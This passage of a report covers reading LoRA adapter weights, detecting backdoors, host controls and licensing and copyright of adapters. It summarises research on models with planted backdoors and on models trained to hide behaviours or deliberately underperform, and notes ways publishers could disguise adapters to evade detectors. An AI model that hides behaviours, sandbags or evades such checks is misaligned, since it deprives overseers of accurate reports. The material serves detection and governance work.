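| Singular values of BA only | 77.3% | 65.6% | 55.1% | 0.98 |
| BA multiplied out | 89.1% | 88.9% | 62.5% | 0.98 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.99 |

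The network that read raw matrices performed at about chance on most tasks, and removing the ambiguity improved results greatly. After training on only rank-4 adapters, GL-net also worked on ranks up to 32, though less well at rank 1.

GL-net's near-perfect predictions of science scores are less impressive than they look, because singular values alone predicted the scores almost as well. Singular values give the strength of each direction of change but not the direction itself. All 2,000 adapters had learned the same kind of task under different training settings, so the network may mostly have detected how far each run had moved the model. The best network design correctly identified a language adapter's training data only 62.5% of the time.

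### W2T and a standard form

Another solution is to convert every adapter to one standard form before a network reads it. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, do this in two stages. QR decomposition splits a matrix into a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 (Q) and a small square matrix that says how to combine them (R). Applied to B and to Aᵀ, it gives

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

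The part in brackets is a small r × r matrix. Its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, and multiplying U by Q_B and V by Q_A gives the decomposition of the whole change. Both files in the earlier example then have one component of strength √40, or about 6.32, with output direction (1, 0) and input direction (0.95, 0.32). The signs of the two directions can still flip together, so W2T fixes them by a rule. In a test, this shorter method took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 for decomposing the full product.

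W2T turns each component into a token. One Transformer combines the tokens within each matrix, giving more weight to the stronger components. A second combines the results from all the adapted matrices into a summary of the whole adapter, and a final layer uses that summary to make predictions.

Han and colleagues trained about 22,000 image adapters on celebrities or single pictures of birds, and 20,000 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one short text labelled by emotion. They trained another 10,000 Llama adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to test predictions of accuracy. The first three rows below give the chance that the reader ranks a random adapter with an attribute above a random one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

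| Task | Best result from raw matrices | GL-net | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's attributes | 60.7% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Bird's attributes | 50.4% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Emotions in a text | 51.8% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Average error in predicted science score | 0.77 points | 0.43 points | 0.32 points |
| Finding adapters for the same task (out of 100) | 35.7 | 44.0 | 65.7 |

The last row is the closest to a search for skills. The software was given an adapter trained on a few examples of a task and had to find others for that task in a collection of 1,296. The collection covered science questions, yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and short Python programs in roughly equal numbers, so a random order would score about 25. W2T scored 99 for science, 88 for programming and 51 for reading, but only 25 for mathematics. Han and colleagues had trained it only to predict ARC-Easy scores,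 which probably helped with the science adapters. The programming result is more encouraging, though writing a short program in one response is much simpler than repairing a repository.

### A latent space of adapters

In a November 2026 paper, Grävinghoff and colleagues studied the structure of a whole population of adapters instead of predicting labels. They used 8,192 rank-1 adapters from a collection of about 65,000, each of which makes the same image generator draw one invented person. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each adapter into a code and rebuilds the adapter from that code. The set of possible codes is called a latent space.

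Some directions in that space correspond to visible attributes. Moving a code along one of them gradually makes the person bald, and moving it along another adds glasses. The same technique worked about as well on the raw weights, so these edits didn't require the autoencoder. The autoencoder's main advantage was stability under noise. Random noise equal to 75% of the normal spread among adapters usually destroyed the face when added to the weights, but left it recognisable when added to the code. One autoencoder could also encode both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, although its error in rebuilding the rank-1 faces rose by about a third.

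A similar map of language adapters could let a repository place a new file near ones it has already catalogued. But this map covers only faces, on one base model and at two very low ranks. The collection also contains several adapters for each person, and near-copies can appear in both the training and test sets, so the measured accuracy is higher than it would be on new people.

### Recovering a change from a finished model

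If a publisher has folded an adapter into a model, anyone with the same base model can recover the change by subtracting the base weights from the released ones. For a rank-16 adapter, the difference in each matrix has rank at most 16, apart from rounding errors, and singular value decomposition puts it in the standard form that W2T uses. But Han and colleagues did not test W2T on folded adapters.

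Subtraction gives a misleading answer if the analyst has the wrong version of the base, because the difference then includes everything the developer changed between versions. It also can't separate combined changes. If a weight has risen by 0.03, the cause may be one adapter, or two that changed it by +0.05 and −0.02. If the model's units have been reordered, the difference is meaningless until the analyst matches them to the base's units, as re-basin methods do.

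Rounding is a subtler problem. It can erase part of an adapter when the adapter is folded into the model, and subtraction recovers only what remains, about a third in the Nemotron example. The remainder is still the right change to study because it is what the released model contains, but it may no longer resemble the adapter that a reader learned to recognise. In a heavily compressed release such as BTL-3 Compact, compression errors in most of the weights could hide the adapter's contribution.

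### Turning a weight change into a description

Labels are limited to what someone thought of in advance, so several methods instead try to describe in words how a model has changed. One does so without running any text through the model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, subtracts a trusted base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and calculates which words the difference affects most. Bulut then gives a language model a one-page summary of these words and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

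Bulut tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, using a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. The phrase made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It missed all 12 cases in which the address changed by one character. With adapters, the method found none of 48 backdoors.

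The summary works best when a change makes a few unusual words more likely, such as those in a new web address. Agent skills may not involve unusual words. Surge's adapter seems to have strengthened the habit of checking work against an independent example, which uses words that every coding model already writes.

Other methods attach the adapter to its base model and study the effect. Africa and colleagues used one for comparison, which runs an image generator from random noise with an empty prompt and trains a classifier on its internal activity. The classifier scored 98.6% at identifying what an adapter had learned, on the same ranking measure as above. This was about as good as the 97.6% from their own method, which reads only the strongest output direction in each weight matrix. Combining the two raised the score to more than 99%, so the weights and the activity held partly different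 information.

A model can also learn to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 small adapters that each made a model bring up a particular topic when it saw a secret code. They then trained one more adapter that, when added to any of these models, makes it name its topic. On 100 new cases, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the extra adapter and 1.21 without it. But when they trained the extra adapter to report the secret code instead, it got none of 100 right. An adapter trained to report topics also could not summarise news stories that a model had learned.

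Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) generalised the approach in *Introspection Adapters*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much wider range of planted behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours they had been trained not to admit. An automated investigator with the introspection adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The method also worked on models trained quite differently from its own examples, as long as they shared the same base model.

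Its reports also include false alarms. On two models that deliberately underperformed to hide their abilities, 33% of the answers described this behaviour, but so did 16% of the answers from models that weren't doing this. A host could use such a tool to decide what to investigate, but couldn't treat its reports as proof.

### Adapters made from agent skills

None of these studies trained a reader to tell adapters that improve an agent from those that don't. The closest work, *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026), tried to recover text skill packages from adapters made to replace them. Using only the weights, the software matched all 37 test adapters to the right package in a list of 237. However, one program had generated all the adapters for the same Qwen3-8B base, and the right package was always on the list, so the result doesn't show that the software can detect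 skills in other adapters.

Identifying which package an adapter came from was also much easier than recovering the package's contents. A network trained to turn the weights into text conveyed only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token package. Its output covered 21% to 23% of the key instructions, and it scored the same when given the wrong adapter, so it was producing generic advice. When Swadha and colleagues ran the adapted model and trained it to write out the package, it recovered 39% to 44%. This worked only for adapters that had stored the text. For adapters trained purely on behaviour, which are more common in practice, the model recovered 1% to 2%.

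For those adapters, Swadha and colleagues had a Claude model run the base and adapted versions side by side and write instructions based on the differences. They tried this on an adapter that raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, from about 25% to 81%. Giving the base model the instructions raised its rate to 58%. But instructions Claude wrote after studying an unrelated adapter still raised the rate to 52%. The six-point difference is small enough to be chance, so Claude probably drew much of the advice from its own knowledge of household tasks. Claude did better at finding arbitrary habits that nobody could guess, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move, and stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions.

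A written description of an agent adapter can be sensible and useful without being evidence of what the adapter contains. Anyone using a tool that generates these descriptions should also run it on an unrelated adapter to see whether the description changes.

### New base models and disguised files

A reader would also need to work on unfamiliar base models, and there is little evidence so far that one can. W2T lost almost no accuracy when it moved from adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to those for version 1.5, but these base models are closely related and the same size. Africa and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each base model. Differences in training method caused them fewer problems. When they varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, their detector could still distinguish almost perfectly between adapters trained on children's faces and those trained on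 adults' faces. They used age in harmless pictures as a stand-in for the illegal material they wanted to detect.

Starting again for every base model would be expensive for agent skill, because someone has to test which of the training adapters have it. Labelling 1,000 adapters with a single pass through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 89,000 agent runs. That might be worthwhile for a popular base with tens of thousands of adapters, but not for one with a few dozen.

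Simple disguises probably won't hide what an adapter does. Rewriting B and A as another equivalent pair has no effect on GL-net or W2T. Africa and colleagues' detector also still worked after rescaling, rounding to 4 bits and adding random noise as large as the weights. In the face experiments, noise of a similar relative size ruined the adapters, so a publisher who tried to disguise an adapter with noise might well break it first.

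More careful disguises are better at evading detection. When Africa and colleagues trained adapters to show a person's age only after a trigger word, the detector's score for recognising age fell from 100% to 83%. They also found two other moderately effective techniques but withheld the details. A publisher could also split a rank-32 adapter into two rank-16 files that users load together, so that neither file contains the whole change. W2T reads one adapter at a time, so it would not analyse the combination.

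Detectors can also fail when a change takes an unfamiliar form. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of toy networks with about 2,000 parameters. A hand-made statistical test scored 93% on one kind of backdoor but 45%, slightly worse than guessing, on a fainter version. The language model scored between 74% and 89% on all four kinds of backdoor. But at the setting where it caught 94% of the first kind, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1% of 100,000 adapters had the target property, a detector with the same error rates would flag 940 adapters correctly and 19,800 wrongly.

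### Running the adapter on agent tasks

Running the model usually reveals more about a language adapter than reading its weights does. Bulut's reviewer found none of the 48 adapter backdoors from the weights, but it found 41 when shown which words the adapted model had become more likely to write on six example tasks. This check needed only twelve passes through the models. Agent skill can be tested directly by comparing the base and adapted models in the same harness, which requires no labelled adapters and works on any base model the tester can run.

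A positive result from such a test is more reliable than a negative one. Danau5tin's adapter does little outside its own harness, so a standard agent test could miss what it adds. A publisher could also train an adapter to show its skill only when given a password. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, twenty ordinary questions revealed almost nothing about the hidden topics, but the adapter trained to report them usually named them correctly.

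Reading the weights could help a tester choose which files to examine more closely, such as those that resemble a known agent adapter or change the weights a lot with no visible effect. But a small change is no reason to skip a file, since the Nemotron coding adapter and TinyLoRA both improved their models with tiny updates.

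## What companies that run uploaded adapters can control

Testing an adapter on agent tasks requires a running copy of its base model. For the largest open-weight models, most people can get one only from a host, a company that runs models on its own hardware for customers. Many hosts also run adapters that customers upload. These hosts can test an adapter, monitor how customers use it or refuse to run it, but they have no control over someone who can run the same adapter elsewhere.

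### One copy of the base, many adapters

*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describe ways for a host to serve many customers' adapters at once without a separate copy of the base model for each. Folding each adapter into its own copy would take 100 copies for 100 adapters, and swapping adapters in and out of a single copy would let the host serve only one adapter at a time.

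Companies that run uploaded adapters keep one copy of the base weights, W, and load every adapter alongside it. Because all customers share W, the software can do the base calculation for a whole batch of requests together. Only the adapter's correction differs between customers, and it requires little extra computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter adds about 1.6% to the number of multiplications.

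Batching is much more efficient because a graphics processor that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. After fetching W once, the processor can use it for many requests. Chen and colleagues found that, for short texts, writing the next token took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for a batch of 32. With many adapters in use, Punica produced 12 times as much text as existing systems on the same hardware, and each token took only 2 milliseconds longer.

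Sheng and colleagues keep adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copy one to the graphics processor only when a request in the current batch needs it. Their software also checks the queue to fetch the next ones early. This let them serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the same division between shared and separate computation in recent systems. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that companies now run thousands of specialised adapters on shared base models.

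Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a catalogue of a million rank-1 adapters for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A check of 256 of them found no errors. A single engine on four graphics processors held up to 550 adapters in memory and used 64 in one batch. In an earlier test, response times stayed in the same range while the catalogue grew from 1,000 to 100,000 adapters. The million files tested storage and lookup, so they don't show that a million useful adapters exist.

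Loading an adapter that isn't yet in the engine's memory is the slow part. When requests for 16 such adapters arrived together, the engine loaded them one after another, and the last took 23 seconds. The Qwen model has many experts, so each adapter consisted of 37,248 small arrays. Packing these into 672 larger arrays made loading 8.5 to 8.7 times faster.

Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* recommends merging the adapter into the base model for customers who need only one adapter, because the first token often takes 10% to 30% longer to arrive with a shared base. Fireworks does the merging itself, so it still has the separate adapter file.

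### What a host can see and do

A host has a copy of the adapter file and knows which account uploaded it, who pays for it and which base model it needs. It also receives every prompt and produces every response. If the customer's harness runs elsewhere, the host sees tool calls only as text, and the result of each call arrives in the next request. The host can usually still follow what an agent is doing, because each request normally includes a record of the earlier steps. But it can't tell from these records whether the adapter is responsible for the agent's behavior, since the base model might do the same work in the same harness.

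A host can check how an adapter changes a model by running the base and adapted models on the same tasks, which is relatively easy when the base is already loaded. In *MinT*, Mind Lab keeps each new adapter unavailable until it has finished loading, because loading new adapters slowed down customers who were already using others. In one trial, loading 32 adapters took 409 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. A host could extend this wait until the adapter had passed a safety test, though a full set of agent tasks might take hours.

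The tester also has to make sure that the adapter is switched on. Fireworks AI warns that if it hasn't validated a hardware configuration for the exact version of the base model, its system may fall back to a default configuration that rejects adapters. The customer may then get the base model's behaviour with no error message. Someone who ran a safety test then would approve an adapter they had never tested. Comparing a few responses with the base model's would usually catch the mistake.

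Approval should cover only the exact file that the host tested. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* (2026) says customers can't currently edit an adapter's files after uploading them, which makes it easy to match a test result to a file. Mind Lab's system records which version of an adapter produced each result. A host with similar records could trace an incident to one upload, then limit the customer's requests, suspend the account or delete the adapter. Deleting it removes only the host's copy, and the customer will normally have another.

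### Current terms and upload checks

Companies that train adapters for customers can see the most. In reinforcement learning, the company generates the model's attempts and receives information about their scores. Thousands of attempts full of tool calls would make the purpose of the training obvious before the adapter was finished.

Thinking Machines Lab runs a service of this kind, Tinker. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor customers' use by automated or manual review, but don't require it to. The company can suspend customers who break its rules, which prohibit illegal, fraudulent and malicious uses and anything else it considers harmful. These rules are broad enough to let it stop someone from training a dangerous agent. But customers can download the weights they have trained, and the company can't see how they use them after that.

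Companies that run uploaded adapters see the finished file and how it is used, but usually not how it was trained. Their published upload requirements are technical, including those of Fireworks AI, Together AI, Cloudflare and Rackspace (*Upload a file to a LoRAAdapter*).

| Host | Main requirements for an uploaded adapter |
|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Rank from 4 to 64, standard files, corrections only to supported matrices |
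| Together AI | Safetensors format, compatible with a supported base model |
| Cloudflare | Rank up to 32, file under 300 MB, at most 100 adapters per account |
| Rackspace | All files present |

BTL-3, at 934 MB, would be too large for Cloudflare, and Fireworks would reject a rank-1 adapter. Both limits apply regardless of what the adapter makes a model do.

Hosts regulate behaviour through their terms. Together AI prohibits material that is obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages crime. It may monitor use to check compliance, and it can suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, a third-party analysis, describes a similar list of prohibited content in Fireworks' terms. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is more detailed and covers the models the company releases, including modified versions. It prohibits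 uses such as writing malicious code, tracking people without authorisation and making fully automated decisions about someone's job or housing. An agent could do all of these things, and the policy doesn't restrict the skills it would need to do them.

None of these procedures or terms includes a test for agent skill. Hosts may run checks they don't publish. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading model developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. But hosts have little commercial reason to exclude agent skill, because many customers want it. Together AI, for example, advertises a product for running open models inside the harness a customer already uses.

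Companies that only store adapters learn the least about how people use them. They know who uploaded and downloaded a file, but they don't receive the prompts when someone runs it on their own computer. Hugging Face labels files as "Safe", but the label is little evidence of how an adapter behaves. For example, in Collinear AI's *lora-adapter-together*, an adapter on the site, the weights, the description page and a small settings file all have the same label. Hugging Face could still remove an adapter after a complaint, or require publishers to describe what it does.

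### Civitai's ban on adapters of real people

Repositories have already removed one kind of adapter on a large scale. Civitai is a site for sharing image generators and adapters for them, including many that reproduce the faces of particular people. Some users made sexual images of people without their consent. Civitai first stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

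In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai was under pressure from payment processors and attributed the change partly to new regulations in the United States and Europe. LA Weekly reports that Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving the site from 23 May because the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content.

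Many users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art, also under pressure from payment processors, announced a "temporary" restriction on pornographic and celebrity content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Other users had organised to save the banned files, downloading more than 5,000 from Civitai and uploading them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

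The ban made these adapters harder to find and cut their publishers off from the largest audience, but the files stayed in circulation. These reports don't show whether people made fewer abusive images afterwards. Payment companies changed the rules at two sites within a few months, but they have much less influence over a site that gives files away.

Agent adapters would be harder to identify than adapters for drawing celebrities. A publisher who wants people to find a celebrity adapter will usually put the celebrity's name on it, while a coding adapter may add agent skill without its description mentioning agents. However, a saved adapter for a trillion-parameter model is useless to someone who can't run the base model, whereas many image generators run on a home computer, so people can use a saved adapter immediately.

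### Which models need a host

People can easily avoid hosts by running small models on their own hardware. BTL-3 Compact, the compressed agent built from a 27-billion-parameter model, is an 8.39 GB file that fits on an ordinary graphics card. If every host banned it, someone who had already downloaded it would barely be affected.

The largest models need many more graphics processors. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, enough to fill 25 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Mind Lab used 64 to train an adapter for Kimi K2, a model of about this size. Even training an adapter for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model used 48, with 32 updating the adapter and 16 generating the model's attempts.

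Compression narrows this gap. BTL-3 Compact uses about 0.31 bytes per parameter, and at that rate a trillion-parameter model would take up roughly 310 GB. A single well-equipped workstation or server can hold that much in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than graphics memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would still need about 870 GB.

Such a machine would be slow. Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that Surge improved, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so at this level of compression the machine would read about 10 GB per token. With memory that supplies 200 GB a second, it could generate at most 20 tokens a second, and an agent run that outputs 50,000 tokens would take at least 42 minutes. A patient person could work at that speed, but a business running hundreds of agents at once could not. Heavy compression also reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did for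 BTL-3. Hosts therefore have the most influence over people who want to run very large models quickly or at scale.

Customers can also rent hardware and run the model themselves. Together AI, for example, offers clusters of graphics processors as well as ready-made model services. Customers can install their own software on a rented cluster, so they may never have to submit an adapter for checking or send their prompts through the company's model service.

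Customers can also avoid adapter checks by merging the adapter into the base model before uploading. Fireworks AI accepts complete custom models, and Together AI accepts fine-tuned versions of any architecture it supports. A host that screened only adapter files would miss these uploads. If it knew which base model the customer had used, it could subtract the base weights to recover the change. It could also test the complete model.

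Folding an adapter into its base model is practical for small models but clumsy for large ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Mind Lab's adapter file was 252 MiB and the folded model was 8 GB. For a trillion-parameter model, the upload would be around 2 TB at full precision, and the customer could no longer share a running copy of the base model with others. If the adapter's changes were very small, rounding could also erase part of the skill.

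Finally, a customer can choose a host in another country. The software behind Punica, S-LoRA and MinT is public, so any company with enough hardware can offer the same service. AWS's documentation site for China includes instructions for running several adapters on one base model. A rule in one country would still affect customers who need a local host for legal or commercial reasons, but a determined user of an open-weight model could use a host abroad.

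### Privacy, cost and legitimate users

Monitoring agents means reading what customers send them, which may include private source code, contracts and email. Together AI lets customers turn off the storage of their prompts and outputs. With storage off, the host could still screen each request while processing it, and would see most of an agent's run because each request includes the earlier steps. But it could not look for patterns across several weeks. Storing the data for safety reasons would create a new target for thieves, and shared hosting already has privacy weaknesses. *LLMs in Cloud* cites research in which prompts leaked through memory that the host shares between customers to avoid processing similar text twice.

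Testing every file in a catalogue of a million would also be far too expensive. A host could test only the heavily used adapters, since one engine in Mind Lab's system holds only a few hundred at a time. Running 300 adapters once through Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 26,700 agent runs, plus 89 for the base model. Testing only popular adapters would miss a dangerous one with a single user, so the host would still need to monitor the rest or check them quickly.

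Hosts would delay developers most by testing every version of an adapter. In *MinT*, reinforcement learning produces a new adapter file after each update, because the engine needs it to generate the next attempts. A run of 240 updates would produce about 240 files, and the developer might release only one. A host could avoid most of this delay by testing an adapter only when it first serves outside users.

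If a company refused every adapter that adds agent skills, it would also block the coding assistants that many customers pay for. It could instead refuse only adapters that make a model complete more harmful tasks. But all eight agents that Hahm and colleagues trained on harmless data completed more harmful tasks afterwards, so this rule could also exclude a large share of ordinary agents unless the company allowed some increase.

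A host may do better to add a safeguard, such as the sentence that Hahm and colleagues put at the start of agents' responses to make them refuse harmful tasks. A user running the model at home can leave that sentence out, but a host that controls how each response starts could insert it for all customers, whichever adapter they load. The host would have to choose the sentence for each base model and test it with the most popular adapters, because the method worked much better on some agents than on others.

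## Whether licences and copyright cover an adapter distributed alone

A host's rules apply only to its own customers, but the developer of an open-weight model attaches a licence to the weights. Whether that licence gives the developer any control over someone else's adapter depends on contract law and copyright law. Under contract law, the developer can enforce terms against people who accepted them, even terms that go further than copyright does. Copyright also applies to people who never accepted the terms, but only if it protects the weights and the adapter copies or adapts them.

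Most people who train or use an adapter also use its base model. But a repository can store the adapter file without storing or running the base, and a customer of a training service such as Tinker can send in data and download the finished adapter without receiving a copy of the base.

### What the licence texts require

People accept Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) by clicking a button or by "using or distributing any portion or element" of the Llama materials. Anyone who distributes the materials, a derivative work of them or a product that contains them must include the agreement and display "Built with Llama". An adapter contains none of Meta's weights, so these duties apply only if it is a "derivative work", which the agreement does not define. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same wording.

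Whatever the file contains, anyone who uses Llama to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then distributes that model must also start its name with "Llama". An adapter's publisher uses Llama in training, but could argue that the adapter is not a model because it cannot run by itself.

Meta's Llama 3 licence came closer to covering adapters than its Llama 3.1 licence does. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison, shows that the earlier licence referred to products that use Meta's materials, while the July 2024 version refers to products that contain them. An adapter for Llama 3 arguably uses the model without containing it. Meta also dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other language models.

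The current agreement leaves the publisher in a fairly strong position. As between Meta and the publisher, the publisher owns any modifications. If Meta terminates the agreement for a breach, the publisher must delete the Llama materials, but Meta defines these as its own model and documentation, so the publisher could apparently keep the adapter. For the multimodal models in Llama 4, however, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence from people living in the European Union and companies based there, unless they are end users of someone else's product. A developer in the EU therefore has no permission from Meta to train an adapter for one of those models.

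Google's terms for Gemma models before version 4 are broader. In the *Gemma Terms of Use*, "Model Derivatives" include all modifications to Gemma and all works based on it, whether or not they contain its weights. An adapter trained for Gemma almost certainly qualifies. Its publisher must give recipients a copy of the agreement, hold them to Google's use restrictions, mark any modified files and include a short notice file. People accept the terms by using or distributing Gemma or a derivative, including through a hosted service, so the wording covers someone who only re-uploads an adapter as well as someone who trains one remotely. If the agreement is terminated, the publisher must delete the derivatives as well as Gemma.

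Responsible-use licences also pass restrictions on to recipients. One example is OpenRAIL-M, used by BigCode, an open collaboration that builds models for writing code. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same or similar use restrictions on recipients. They must also keep the model card and provide one at least as good for the modified version. An adapter's only use is to produce a modified version, which weakens any argument a publisher could make that the adapter alone is a set of changes and not a modified version.

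Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, so people can use and change the work for any purpose. According to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), both require people to keep the original notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to document changes and includes patent rights. These duties hardly affect an adapter distributed alone. The MIT licence requires its notice in copies and "substantial portions" of the original, and an adapter is neither a copy nor a substantial portion. Apache 2.0 excludes works that "remain separable from" the original from its definition of derivative works, and an adapter loaded beside its base is easy to separate.

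| Licence | Does it cover an adapter alone? | What the publisher must pass on | Later user who never clicked to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | Unclear | If covered, the agreement, "Built with Llama" and a name starting with "Llama" | Accepts by using the base |
| Gemma before version 4 | Almost certainly | The agreement, use restrictions and notices | Accepts by using the base or the adapter |
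| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Probably | Similar use restrictions and a model card | Depends on whether the publisher passed on the restrictions |
| Apache 2.0 | Probably not | Probably nothing; otherwise the licence and notices | Has no restrictions on use to accept |
| MIT | No | Nothing | Has no restrictions on use to accept |

The last column describes what the licensors wrote, and a court might not enforce all of it. US courts generally hold people to terms accepted by use only if they had reasonable notice of them. Meta shows its agreement to anyone who downloads Llama from it, but people who get a re-uploaded copy with no licence file may not see the terms. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) calls the enforceability of responsible-use licences an open question and considers them better at setting norms than at binding people.

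Whether an adapter's publisher passed on the base model's licence terms matters little to most users, though, because they also need the base model and normally see its licence when they download it. Only people who handle the adapter without the base model depend on what the publisher included.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

If a later user never made a contract, the developer has to rely on copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes open-source licences as copyright licences at their core. They permit things that copyright would otherwise forbid, and someone who ignores the conditions may lose that permission. But if copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them.

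The argument against copyright in an adapter is that no person chose any of its weights. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office refuses to register works made purely by AI, and that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Court left the position in place without ruling on it, and the case did not concern model weights. The same reasoning might still apply to adapters, because a training program sets each weight much as an image generator sets each pixel.

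Developers can reply that the weights express people's choices of training data, network design and training method. This is harder to argue for the particular numbers in the file, because a second training run with the same choices but a different random start would produce quite different numbers. Copyright protects the way someone expresses something, but not a method or a useful result.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed on whether standard licences can govern weights, or under what conditions. If copyright doesn't protect trained weights, an adapter publisher's separate licence, such as the one for BTL-3, is no stronger against third parties than the base model's licence.

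### Two cases on video-game add-ons

If copyright does protect the base model, its developer has the exclusive right to make derivative works from it, and an adapter published against the developer's terms could infringe that right. The closest US precedents are two decisions about video game add-ons from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Meta and Google name California courts in their terms, so these decisions would probably matter in a dispute over Llama or Gemma.

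The Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, an add-on that fit between a game cartridge and the console. A player could enter codes to change up to three features of a game, such as a character's strength. The device blocked the value the cartridge sent for each feature and substituted another. It did not change the cartridge's data, and its effects disappeared when the game ended.

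The court held that the altered game was not a derivative work, because a derivative work must incorporate the protected work in some "concrete or permanent form". The Game Genie was "useless by itself" and did not replace demand for Nintendo's cartridges. The court contrasted the Game Genie case with an earlier one, in which a chip sold to speed up arcade games had copied and replaced much of the original chip.

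An adapter loaded beside its base resembles the Game Genie in most of these respects. It changes the results of the base's calculations while the model runs, without altering the base file. It does nothing without the base, so its users still need a copy of the developer's model. But an adapter is a permanent file with millions of fixed values, while Game Genie players had to re-enter their codes for each game.

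That difference makes the Ninth Circuit's *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (1998) relevant. Players of the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D* could design their own levels and share them online. Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD without permission. Each level was a file of instructions for placing pictures. The file contained none of the game's art, which the software fetched from the player's own copy. The court compared the arrangement to a paint-by-numbers kit, in which the instructions show where the blue goes but the paint comes from the owner's palette.

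The court rejected both of Micro Star's main arguments. It found that the displays existed in a permanent form because the level files described them in exact detail, as sheet music describes a melody. It also found that the missing pictures made no difference, because Micro Star had taken the story of Duke Nukem and each new level was in effect an unauthorised sequel. The court was ruling on whether to halt sales before a trial, so it decided only that FormGen, the game's owner, was likely to win.

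A developer who wants to control adapters can best argue from this case that an adapter is also a set of exact instructions. Together with the base, it determines every weight of the adapted model, just as a level file and the art library determine every picture on the screen. The adapted model may also be almost identical to the original, like the coding model that Sandha and colleagues made from Nemotron. In a footnote, the court observed that the level files worked only with *Duke Nukem 3D*, and that they would not have taken its expression if another game could have used them to tell a different story. This also helps the developer, because most adapters work only with one base model or its close relatives.

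But an adapter differs from the new Duke Nukem levels in what it takes from the original. Duke Nukem's character, setting and adventures were recognisable in those levels, and the court remarked that a book about him would infringe even without pictures. A language model has no characters or plot. If copyright protects anything in the base model, it is presumably the particular set of numbers, and nobody can reconstruct those from the adapter. The base model influenced every number in the adapter during training, but under both decisions influence isn't enough, because a derivative work has to incorporate something protected.

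On this reasoning, an ordinary adapter is closer to the Game Genie than to the *Duke Nukem* levels, though neither case involved trained weights and a court could see it differently. The answer may also depend on how the adapter was trained. In one of Mind Lab's experiments, the adapters started from directions calculated from the base model's matrices. If such a direction remains after training, the adapter file contains something taken from the base model, although it is a mathematical property of the matrix and not a copy of its entries.

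Folding the adapter into the base changes the answer, because the resulting file contains the base in a permanent form, often with most of its numbers unchanged. If copyright protects the base at all, anyone who publishes the folded model is copying the base and needs the developer's permission.

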